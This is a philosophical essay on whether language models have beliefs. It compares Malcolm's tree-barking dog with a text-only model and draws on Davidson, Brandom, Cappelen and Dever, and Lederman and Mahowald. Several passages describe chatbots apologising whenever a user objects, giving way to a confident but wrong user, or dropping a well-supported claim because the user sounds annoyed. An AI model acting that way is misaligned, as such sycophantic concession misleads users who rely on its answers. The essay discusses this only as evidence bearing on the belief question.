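# Do language models have beliefs? Language without perception or bodily action, compared with animals

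## Two opposite cases: the dog and the text-trained model

Philosophers use the word "belief" for a state of taking something to be the case, such as that it is raining. People have long asked whether animals have beliefs. They now ask the same about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models produce fluent and often correct statements on almost any subject. The two cases are nearly opposite, since animals perceive the world and move about in it but do not speak, while a language model trained only on text writes very well but has never perceived or moved anything.

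### Malcolm's dog

The philosopher Norman Malcolm supplied the best-known example of an animal that seems to have a belief. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak," as quoted in Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025). The remark is natural because barking at an empty tree makes sense for an animal that wants the cat and is wrong about where it is.

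Suppose someone asks a text-only model, one trained only on text and given only text as input, where a cat goes when a dog chases it. A competent model will answer that cats usually climb something or squeeze into a gap too small for the dog, and it will give reasons if asked. Judged by what it can put into words, it is far better informed than the dog. But as Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, such systems have never seen a rainbow or handled a hammer. They have never seen or touched a cat either.

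The dog can see and smell its surroundings, chase the cat, and gain something from catching it. But it has no words, so nobody can ask whether it takes the thing in the tree for a cat, for that particular cat, or just for something furry that runs. The model can readily put such distinctions into words, but it cannot perceive the garden, has no limbs, and has no evident interest in catching anything. The two could also be wrong about different things. The dog is wrong about a particular cat and tree on one afternoon, whereas the model's answer concerns cats in general and cannot address the cat in the maple until somebody describes the situation to it.

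### What a belief is

Most philosophers consider belief a propositional attitude, a state such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The content of a belief is what its holder takes to be the case. If the dog believes that the cat is up the oak and the cat's owner fears that it is, they have different attitudes with the same content.

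The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates occurrent beliefs, which a person has in mind at the moment, from standing beliefs, which are stored until something brings them to mind. Malcolm relied on a related distinction. He would say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but not that it "has the thought that" the cat is up the tree, because those words imply that the dog frames a proposition. Österman's *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human* explains that, for Malcolm, someone who says the dog thinks this is describing what the dog does, not guessing at a hidden cause of it. Malcolm wrote of an infant reaching for its bottle that the belief is "nothing other than this behaviour in these circumstances". If that is right, the dog hardly needs words to have beliefs, but it matters a good deal that the model's only behaviour is writing.

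Many philosophers would say instead that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three parts of this role: evidence typically produces the belief, the belief leads its holder to act in ways that would satisfy the holder's desires if the belief were true, and the holder uses it as a premise when reasoning about something else. Malcolm's dog fits the first two parts well, since it saw the cat running and went up against the oak. It is harder to tell what the dog could infer from the cat's being there. A text-only model can write out inferences at length, but text is its only evidence and producing text is its only action.

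Three views differ on what it takes to have a state with this role. Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways best understood by ascribing them. An interpreter watching the dog assumes that it is acting sensibly from its own point of view and looks for beliefs and desires that would make the barking sensible. Representationalism is the view that to have a belief is to have an inner state with that content playing the right role. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a well-known version in which the inner state is a sentence in a "language of thought". This is not a language anyone speaks, so an animal might have it too. Dispositionalism is the view that to have a belief is to be disposed to act and respond in ways that fit it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there when thirsty, to say yes when asked, and to be surprised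 if there is none.

A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how these views differ. An alien, Rudolfo, arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, with habits and reactions that are normal for a human. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can credit him with the belief that a field goal is worth three points without examining what is inside his head. Representationalists can do so only if he has suitable internal representations. This difference used to have little practical bearing on machines. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, older writers mostly counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a very generous dispositionalism. The difference matters more for language models, since their inner workings may be rich enough to satisfy some representationalists as well.

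### How a text-only model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text.

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The cat ran up the stairs." The model receives the first five words and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With invented figures, it might give 0.60 to "tree", 0.25 to "stairs", 0.10 to "wall" and 0.05 to everything else together. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, "stairs", so here it is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly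 to lower the loss. If "stairs" afterwards gets 0.30, the loss on this example drops to about 1.20. Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words.

Pretraining doesn't check whether any cat ran up any stairs. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this as an obvious first reason for doubt, because pretraining rewards plausible continuations and puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the world or the truth. The pressure could still be indirect, since knowing something about cats, trees and staircases would help the model make its predictions. Researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether they acquire such knowledge.

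Such an examination looks at what happens between input and output. Each token enters as a long list of numbers that carries no information about its neighbours. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The model uses the list from the last layer to compute probabilities for the next token. The numbers in these lists are temporary and are called activations. Goldstein and Levinstein place any mental representations in the activations, not in the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

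Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at conversation. If asked where cats hide from dogs, it may respond with another question, as if continuing a list of quiz questions. Post-training is further training that makes the model useful. Developers train it on examples of prompts with good responses, then adjust it towards the responses that human raters prefer. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is a mistake to picture it as a filter over an unchanged core.

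The training objective therefore cannot settle by itself whether language models have beliefs. People often dismiss these systems as only predicting the next word, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This dismissal overlooks post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured dogs that left descendants, but that is not all dogs do. Rejecting the dismissal does not show that models have beliefs.

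The bare model also differs from the chatbot. The model only computes probabilities for the next token. To produce a reply, a program picks one token by some rule, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats. The company that sells the chatbot typically adds standing instructions, safety filters and perhaps a store of past conversations. With the invented figures from before training, a program that always picks the most likely token will always write that the cat ran up the tree, while one that samples according to the probabilities will write "stairs" about one time in four. The same model can therefore produce different assertions, so anyone who asks what "it" believes has to specify whether they mean the model or the chatbot. Goldstein and Levinstein direct questions about inner representation mainly at the model and questions about dispositions to act mainly at the chatbot,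 which seems sensible. The distinction also matters for memory. If a user mentions the maple, that information is in the text of the conversation but does not change the weights, so the next conversation starts without it unless the product saves it.

### Linguistic competence and Descartes' tests

The linguist Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence a model might have. Formal competence is command of a language's grammar, and functional competence is the ability to use the language to do things, such as answer a question, make a request or argue a point. A speaker could know the grammar and be able to do little with it. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," for example, is grammatical but conveys no information.

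The evidence on grammar is strong. Researchers give a model an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". A system that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability. Modern models get a wide range of such cases right, and Millière and Buckner report two kinds of experiment that make a shallow trick unlikely. In one, models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side could also handle sentences with many words between them. In the other, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and its subject-verb agreement got worse, which shows that the model had been using that information.

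Functional competence is more uneven. Models reliably pass short versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell the machine from a person, and the best ones match or beat people on many academic and professional examinations. But Millière and Buckner also describe models that succeed at a task and then fail when its wording is changed superficially, as one would expect if some of the right answers came from familiarity with similar questions. A good score is therefore evidence of an underlying ability, but it can be misleading.

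René Descartes thought no machine could come close to this. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he allowed that a machine might utter words, but found it inconceivable that one should give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest people can. He also proposed a test of action. He considered reason "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations", so he expected a creature with reason to cope sensibly with unfamiliar circumstances, and one without it to do some things brilliantly and others not at all.

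Descartes held that animals fail both tests. His argument from speech, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* sets it out, rules out other explanations for why animals don't talk. A lack of speech organs cannot explain it, because magpies and parrots can pronounce words and people born deaf invent signs. Low intelligence and immaturity cannot explain it either, because very unintelligent people talk and animals never grow into speech. He concluded that animals have no thoughts to express. Malcolm's distinction weakens this conclusion, because a dog that cannot entertain the thought that the cat is in the tree may still think that it is. The argument from action has also been challenged. Honeybees trained to pick the corridor with the same colour as the entrance later picked the one with the same smell, without further training. They seem to have applied a general rule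 to a new case, although a corridor task involving two senses covers far less than all kinds of situations.

Language models challenge Descartes' speech test. He set the bar at what the dullest person can manage, and it is hard to maintain that current models fall short of that, though a determined critic can point to their brittle failures as evidence that no model answers everything appropriately. The action test barely applies to a text-only model, which can act only through words. Descartes could treat speech and sensible action as two signs of a single faculty because he believed that they were either both present or both absent in every case he knew. A text-only model has a great deal of speech but almost no sensible action.

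### The text-only model as a test case

The leading models of 2026 take in images as well as text and use tools, so the text-only model is no longer typical. Lin describes pretraining that increasingly includes material other than text, and products that treat a model's output as an action, such as a database query, and feed the result into the next prompt. Models that also take in images, sound or video are called multimodal, and models that run in a loop of using tools, seeing the results and choosing the next step are called agentic. The text-only model is still worth studying because it isolates what language can supply without a camera or tools.

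Three criteria for belief bear on the dog and the text-only model. Under the language criterion, which the philosopher Donald Davidson defended, only a creature with language can have beliefs, so the dog has none. Under the grounding criterion, a state is a belief about something only if it is suitably connected to that thing, which favours the dog that has chased a cat. Under the action criterion, a state is a belief only if it guides action toward what its holder wants. A text-only model can meet this criterion only if writing counts as acting and the model wants something.

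## The view that belief requires language

Davidson thought Malcolm was wrong about the dog. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he argued that thought and language depend on each other. Many readers were not persuaded, so he took a different route in "Rational Animals" (1982). In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he said his considerations were nothing like a demonstration and rested partly on what he thought people know about creatures like themselves.

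### Davidson's argument

Taken together, the two essays make a case with five steps:

1. Nobody can have just one belief. Each belief needs many others around it, most of them true.
2. A creature with that many beliefs must be open to surprise, because things can turn out otherwise than it believed.
3. To be surprised is to come to believe that an earlier belief was false. So the creature must have the concept of belief, which means grasping that what it takes to be so and what is so can differ.
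4. A creature can get that grasp only by communicating in language, which includes interpreting what others say.
5. Therefore only a creature with language can have beliefs.

In "Rational Animals", Davidson begins his case for the claim about networks by supposing that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. He asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat is up the oak without believing that it is up the oldest tree, even though they are the same tree, but Davidson cannot see what would settle the matter for a dog. Someone might answer that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it, however the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of it in some way, and that thinking of it as a tree takes general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves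 or needles, and burn. He has no fixed list in mind, but he sees no reason to call the dog's belief a belief about a tree unless the dog has many beliefs like these.

The argument still allows that a dog could have a smaller network of beliefs, about things that cats can run up and dogs can't. Davidson conceded that the argument suggests only that there cannot be much thought without language. By this standard, a text-only model seems a better candidate for belief than the dog, because it can write out any number of facts about trees and how they follow from one another.

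An obvious objection is that people successfully predict what dogs will do by ascribing desires and beliefs to them, and have no better general method. Davidson accepted this but denied that it makes the ascriptions true. He imagined an onlooker who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains one's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. The onlooker may have no better explanation, but he is mistaken. The missile moves that way because its designers had the desire and beliefs that he ascribes to it. Davidson admitted that dogs are far more like people than missiles are, and that we often have no better explanation of what dogs do. The example therefore shows only that a useful ascription can be false, and Davidson still had to say what dogs lack.

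Davidson's answer was the understanding that a belief can be false, and he used surprise to explain it. Suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised in Davidson's sense, he has to notice the difference between what he believed and what he has found, which means having a belief about a belief. Just ceasing to believe in the coin is not enough. Davidson held that nobody could have the stock of beliefs needed to have any at all without being open to such surprises, though he did not mean that every thought comes with a second thought about it.

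The philosopher Donald Weiss described a case in which behaviour alone seems to reveal surprise. He imagined Arthur, a super-dog from another planet who lives alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of shiny metal, tries to hammer it and finds it no softer than before. He tries again more carefully, paces about, sits staring for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson thought that Weiss's description assumed some of what was in dispute, but he agreed that if Arthur is surprised, Arthur has beliefs. They disagreed about whether a creature without language could be surprised in the required sense.

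Davidson brought in language because two people who understand each other, and especially two who disagree, must be considering the same propositions and treating them as true or false of one shared world. He compared this to triangulation. Someone bolted to the ground can tell which direction an object lies in, but working out its distance takes sightings from two places. Similarly, two creatures that respond to the same object and talk to each other about it can place it in a world independent of them both. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that this is the only way to arrive at the idea of objective truth, but he had no idea what another way would be.

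The philosopher Adina Roskies attacks the argument at this point, where it is weakest. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies (2015) uses the name "Davidson's Master Argument" for the reasoning that belief requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. She replies that infants and monkeys show surprise without language. In the psychologist Karen Wynn's experiments, five-month-old infants saw one toy go behind a screen and then another. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes.

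A defender of Davidson can say that longer looking shows only a failed expectation, not a belief that the expectation was false. But suppose we set a stricter test, on which having the concept of belief means being able to work out what someone with a mistaken belief will do. On the usual reading of the experiments, children can't do this until about four, yet two- and three-year-olds talk and plainly have beliefs. Roskies allows for an intermediate ability, explaining what others do by attributing beliefs to them, and finds no compelling evidence of it in animals. Davidson could require only this ability, but he would then need a new argument that having beliefs depends on it.

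### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Suppose that Davidson is right all the same. His thesis is a conditional:

*If something has beliefs, then it has language.*

Add that the dog has no language, and it follows that the dog has no beliefs. Anyone who wants to argue from language to belief in the case of a chatbot needs a different conditional:

*If something has language, then it has beliefs.*

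Davidson's thesis that belief requires language does not imply that everything with language has beliefs, just as the fact that all whales are mammals does not imply that all mammals are whales. The thesis can rule out beliefs in anything without language, but it does not justify concluding from a chatbot's language that it has beliefs.

Roskies suggests that Davidson took language to be both necessary and sufficient for propositional attitudes, and Davidson did write that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature can distinguish what it believes from what is the case. But by having language, he meant being able to express one's thoughts and to understand the speech and thoughts of others. Anything that can do this already has thoughts, so the claim that language in this sense is sufficient for thought is true but nearly trivial. It is harder to establish whether a chatbot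 has language in Davidson's sense, and its fluent sentences are not enough by themselves to show that it does. Philosophers who hold that competent speech is enough for belief need their own argument for that claim.

### A chatbot that admits a mistake

One way to look for understanding behind the sentences is to look for surprise. Suppose a user tells a text-only chatbot that her cat has run up the oak, adding that she didn't see it very well, and the chatbot advises her to lean a ladder against the oak. She writes back that the oak is empty and the cat is in the maple. The chatbot agrees, says it was wrong about the oak, and apologizes.

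Surprisal, also called surprise, measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model, and is the same quantity as the loss in training. It differs from surprise in Davidson's sense because a high value does not amount to a judgement that anything was mistaken. For example, an odd but true fact can have higher surprisal than a popular myth.

The apology is not much better evidence. Human writing contains many concessions after objections, and human raters may well prefer gracious replies, so a model could learn to concede whenever a user objects. If the chatbot apologises just as readily when its answer was correct, the objection is prompting the apology, whether or not there was an error. The model also computes each reply from the transcript, and a developer can insert a false statement there and label it as the chatbot's own. If the chatbot apologises for that too, it is responding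 to the transcript, regardless of what, if anything, it believed earlier.

Registering a disagreement is also different from grasping an error. Butterfill's *awareness of belief* describes Tom, who thinks that it isn't raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is. Davidson would say that Tom could not be aware of both beliefs without being aware that one of them must be false, because he held that being aware of a belief involves appreciating that it might be false. Other philosophers think this is possible. A chatbot might likewise track that one message mentions an oak and another a maple, and continue the conversation suitably, without treating either message as false.

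Better evidence would come from what the chatbot does with the correction. If it grasps the error, it should tell the user to move the ladder to the maple without being asked, and it should be able to add that a dog barking at the oak is making the same mistake. A reply that admits the mistake and then explains how to climb the oak has only the wording of a correction. The chatbot should also distinguish a mistake from a change in the facts. If the cat was in the oak at noon and jumped to the maple at one o'clock, the statement made at noon was true and needs no apology. The chatbot should disagree with a user who insists that maples have no branches. It should also sometimes notice an error without being told, for instance when the user mentions in passing that somebody felled the oak last spring.

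Capable chatbots can often handle such things in a short exchange, but they also sometimes give way to a confident user who is wrong, so the result of the test probably depends on the subject and how hard the user pushes. Even a perfect result would not have satisfied Davidson. Calling the chatbot surprised assumes that its first answer expressed a belief, much as Weiss's description of Arthur assumed that Arthur had believed something about the metal. Still, if a chatbot passed every check of this kind, it would be hard to say what it lacked in its use of language. Davidson's own reason for excluding such a machine concerned its relation to the world.

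### Davidson's "Turing's Test" and the replies to it

Davidson died in 2003, well before today's language models (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). In "Rational Animals" he declined to say whether the way computers come into existence is all that keeps them from being rational. But "Turing's Test" (1990) discusses a machine that communicates only in writing. It responds to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. The essay appears in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), and his widow, the philosopher Marcia Cavell, summarises it in her introduction to the book.

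Davidson held that typed answers can be evidence that a machine has the syntax of a language, meaning its rules for putting words together, but cannot show that it means anything by the words. In his view, an interpreter has to observe what causes a speaker's responses in the world they share to find out what the speaker means. He also held that a speaker needs a history of dealings with other people and with objects to mean anything. A traveller who doesn't know the local language might notice that people say a certain word when a cat runs past but not when a dog does, and guess that it means "cat". The judge in Turing's test can't make this kind of observation, because the judge sees only that the machine types "cat" after certain other words.

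Davidson objected that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". Critics more often complain that it ignores what goes on inside, but Davidson was content to judge from the outside. He also did not think that examining the machine's program would help. In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", he compared knowing a program to knowing an animal's nervous system. He allowed that a system might represent information, and even goals, without our being entitled to interpret it as having that information or those goals. A representationalist would be slower to accept this, because on that view an inner state with the right content and role is a belief.

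If Davidson is right, a text-only model has no beliefs, however well it writes, because it has never shared a world with anybody in the way he thought meaning requires. His philosophy also denies beliefs to the dog, which perceives the garden and the cat but has no language.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts part of this argument but rejects its conclusion. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that responds just like an ordinary man called John but came together in a laboratory, or by accident in a sandstorm. Kuczynski accepts that Robo-John refers to nobody when it says "Plato was wise", because it has no causal connection to Plato. But he argues that a brain in a vat would also have no connection to Plato or to water, but could still dream and do mathematics. It could also understand what a leg is, because a leg is defined by its function. In his view, the missing connections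 take away some concepts but not the ability to think. He agrees with Davidson that Turing was wrong, but leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a machine cannot think at all from the fact that it cannot think about Plato. It is weaker support for the claim that language models think than it might seem, because the brain in a vat is a duplicate of a human brain. Readers already assume that such a brain thinks, but nobody is entitled to assume this about a language model at the outset. Davidson would probably also deny that the isolated brain keeps its other concepts, since he held that all thought depends on communication about a shared world. Still, a text-only model has at least an indirect connection to cats, because it learned from sentences that people often wrote after seeing them, while Robo-John, a robot assembled by a sandstorm,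 has none. Whether an indirect connection is enough depends on the grounding criterion.

More recent authors have applied Davidson's ideas directly to language models. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, concludes that these models challenge his objection to Turing without overcoming it, and calls for tests that take interaction and context into account. She recalls PC Therapist, a program that convinced five of ten judges at the first Loebner Prize contest, a public version of Turing's test held in 1991. Its whimsical replies didn't add up to a coherent conversation, but the judges read sense into them. The case counts less against current models, which can keep to a subject for pages.

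Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that a model's apparent grasp of meaning comes from the experience, causal contact and norms of the human beings whose already meaningful text it exploits. Davidson similarly said that the beliefs that explained the missile's path belonged to its designers. But the designers had the same beliefs that the onlooker ascribed to the missile. When a chatbot works out from a user's description which of her trees the cat could have reached, there may be no author who ever had a belief about those trees.

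Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, discusses Davidson's theory of meaning, according to which an utterance means what the speaker intended and the hearer understood, even if the words conventionally mean something else. The standard example is Mrs Malaprop, from Sheridan's play *The Rivals* (1775). Koťátko imagines her pointing to a line of verse and calling it "a nice derangement of epitaphs", when she means an arrangement of epithets. A kind listener responds to what she meant. Koťátko describes how a language model could do the same. It assigns a very low probability to "derangement" and "epitaphs" at that point, searches for probable words that resemble them, substitutes "arrangement" and "epithets", and continues from the corrected sentence. He can describe this process without saying that the model believes or intends anything.

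The example bears on Davidson's argument because he held that a creature comes to grasp error by interpreting speakers, and interpreting Mrs Malaprop's remark requires separating what she said from what she thought she was saying. If a model can produce the right answer just by swapping improbable words, that answer is poor evidence that the model grasps error. However, Koťátko is sketching how a model could do this, and he does not claim to have found that any actual model works this way.

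He also argues that much polite conversation is habitual, with each sentence prompting the next, so he doubts that communicative intentions always distinguish human talk from a machine's output. He is probably right about polite conversation. But someone talking out of habit can stop and say what she really thinks, and Davidson required only that speakers be able to do this, even if they often don't.

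### Brandom's commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom also ties belief to language, but he emphasizes responsibility. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he treats an assertion as a move in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A woman who asserts that the cat is in the maple commits herself to that claim and to its consequence that the cat is in a tree. She also loses the right to say that the cat is indoors, and she owes a reason if someone challenges her. People keep track of one another's commitments and of what each person is entitled to say, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. He uses commitments of this kind to explain most of what other philosophers explain in terms of belief.

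One of his examples is a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be perfectly reliable, but it has not claimed anything, because it does not treat the remark as a reason to say that the thing is coloured or not to say that it is green.

Within a single conversation, a text-only chatbot does much better than the parrot. If it has written that the cat is in the maple, a user can ask why, draw out a consequence or point to a conflict with something it wrote earlier, and it will usually defend the claim or withdraw it. It can also point out that the user has contradicted herself. The transcript records the score. Brandom's account makes the chatbot's failures easy to describe. When the chatbot drops a well-supported claim merely because the user sounds annoyed, it gives up a commitment without a reason.

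A critic could object that the text amounts to a set of commitments only because users treat it as one. On Brandom's account this treatment matters, because commitments exist only where participants in a practice treat one another as having them. But his account also requires the speaker to be a participant, who acknowledges commitments and acts on them. If writing counts as acting, there is a reasonable case that a language model meets this requirement for as long as the conversation lasts.

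Holding a chatbot to what it has said is much harder across several conversations. Suppose the user returns the next day and says, "You told me to use the ladder." Unless the product saves past conversations, the chatbot cannot check this, so it can neither stand by the advice nor take it back. The same model may also be running thousands of other conversations, and because its replies are sampled, it can give opposite answers to the same doubtful question in two of them. If the model is the speaker, it has incompatible commitments with nobody to reconcile them. Treating each conversation as having its own speaker removes the conflict, but each speaker then lasts only as long as its transcript. The problem is less severe for well-known general facts. A good model will say in nearly every conversation that cats climb trees, so it has a stable position on such matters.

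A stored memory helps by giving the chatbot a record of what it wrote last time. People with severe amnesia also depend on records, and they keep at least some of their commitments after forgetting that they made them. But the chatbot still has no clear way to make good on a commitment once somebody has relied on it. In practice the responsibility tends to fall on the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and it rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot dated from 2022 and may not have used a large language model, and legal liability is not the same as Brandom's commitment, but the tribunal did have to decide who was answerable for an assertion.

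### Which of these criteria a text-only model meets

A text-only model has language in the sense that it produces grammatical, relevant and well-connected sentences, but neither Davidson nor Brandom thought this enough for belief. A more demanding criterion would require a speaker to revise what follows from a mistake and to resist bad corrections. A text-only chatbot can meet that criterion in principle, and testers can find out whether a particular one does. A good chatbot would also satisfy the inferential part of Brandom's account for the length of a conversation. If he is right that a speaker must remain answerable for what it has said, a model without memory fails, and a product with memory is a doubtful case.

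Davidson's full account excludes the text-only model because the account requires a shared world. Someone who rejects that requirement but keeps the rest of his argument has no comparable reason to exclude the model. The dog meets none of these criteria, which is awkward for anyone who thinks it was simply mistaken about the tree. They can still think so, because Davidson admitted that he could not show that language is the only way to acquire the idea of error.

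## The view that competent speech is enough for belief

Davidson's thesis can count against a creature without language having beliefs, but it doesn't show that a fluent chatbot has them. Some philosophers think fluency is enough. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) conclude from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT that it is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They allow that it may reason badly where people reason well, and vice versa, but they don't think this makes it any less of a believer.

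### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever start with an everyday exchange. A user asks a chatbot what the capital of France is, and it understands the question and tells her the answer, Paris. They treat this as a plain observation, like noticing that a colleague has answered a question. They then add a series of conditionals. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. By this reasoning, a chatbot that correctly tells a user where cats go when dogs chase them believes that cats climb things and intended to tell her so.

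Cappelen and Dever imagine someone called Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the capital of Spain. They reply that Adam has given up the usual way of finding out what anybody knows. Teachers set examinations because correct answers indicate knowledge, and a friend who can say who directed *Pierrot le Fou* is a good person to ask about other French films. If Adam accepts this inference for people but not for Claude, he needs to justify the difference. They add that he has no explanation for why Claude keeps getting capitals right.

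Adam can reply that training left the network with regularities that connect "Spain", "capital" and "Madrid", and that these explain the correct answers and predict more of them. Cappelen and Dever would say that he has just described how Claude knows. But "answer" also has a weaker sense. A railway timetable answers the question of when the next train leaves, and nobody concludes that the timetable believes anything. A user who sees the word "Madrid" on a screen has received an answer in at least this weaker sense, but the argument needs the stronger one.

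Cappelen and Dever defend the stronger reading by appealing to people's skill at recognising minds. People almost never mistake a refrigerator for something with beliefs, or a neighbour for a mindless object. If pressed, the two philosophers would put the success rate well above 99 per cent. They discuss ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies, which seems to have fooled some users briefly. In the best-known transcript, a company vice-president who did not know he was typing to a program lost patience after four of its sentences. People have spent far longer talking to current models, and many still judge that the models say and believe things.

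This record consists almost entirely of easy cases. Until recently, only human beings could keep up a long conversation, so someone who could detect only fluent conversation would have done as well as someone who could detect belief. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this difficulty but reply that people don't seem to judge by what kind of creature something appears to be, since they readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. That is some evidence that bodily shape matters little to us, but not that we could pick out something that talks like a believer and isn't one, because the strange creatures of fiction talk like believers too.

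### Naming something new

Another argument that chatbots have beliefs starts from a theory on which they have none. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism and develop it as far as they can before raising a problem for it.

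A photocopy of a page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if it was made by accident, because its words trace back to what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference. The biographer's own writing has basic reference, which by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. If language models are like libraries, their words can have only derivative reference.

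New sentences do not refute this. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its stock of texts and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had written it before, but it is meaningful because its words come from meaningful text and the program preserves the original's structure. A program that drew words at random could produce the same sentence, but the word order would be a fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string as a whole would mean nothing. They think modern models are more like the name-swapping program, since a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

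Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, published a pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Readers who know some French history will recognise Robespierre. Very probably no text in the training data uses "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from that data, as a copied "Shakespeare" does.

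In their other example, the thing named is new as well. Suppose a model draws a cat out of keyboard characters, names the left ear Pim and the tail Osk, and then remarks that Osk is longer than Pim. If the drawing is original, nobody had referred to that tail before. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage tasks of this kind but did not test whether they could, so their argument from the drawing is about what would follow if they could.

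A defender of the library view could look for human intentions somewhere other than the training text, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- The raters who guided post-training might have supplied them, but a model without that training could probably do the task too.
- The developers might have intended the outputs to mean something. But another team could have built the same model merely to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced meaningful text.
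- The user might have intended the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But if a random word generator happened to produce the same prompt, Lederman and Mahowald think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might supply the meaning. They find this the most promising reply, but a reader can equally well understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand, and that sentence means nothing.

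These answers depend on judgements about unusual cases, and a defender may not share those judgements. In the random prompt case, for example, it seems quite reasonable to say that nobody has referred to anyone until there is a reader.

Lederman and Mahowald then bring in interpretationism, the view that having beliefs is a matter of behaving in ways best explained by beliefs. The simplest explanation of the output is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts the model's answers to further questions, for instance that Starlight practised law. Saying that a falling apple wants to reach the ground has no such advantage, since gravity is just as simple an explanation and predicts more. If interpretationism is true, the success of the explanation is direct evidence that the model has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who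 gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that models have beliefs, though they do not claim that it is true.

The increase may be small. Suppose a woman is 30 per cent confident in interpretationism. She gives models a 50 per cent chance of having beliefs if the view is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Her overall probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. If she raises the 50 per cent to 80 because of the new names and changes nothing else, her overall probability rises to 0.31.

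It is also unclear when the model chose Robespierre. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot playing twenty questions. It says that it has thought of an object, but it need not have settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits the clues. Similarly, when GPT-4 had written only that Starlight was born in the eighteenth century, the text may not yet have been about anyone in particular. A model that writes private notes before replying could avoid this problem by naming Robespierre in them. The drawing example also avoids it, because the tail is already on the page when the model names it, but unfortunately Lederman and Mahowald did not test that example.

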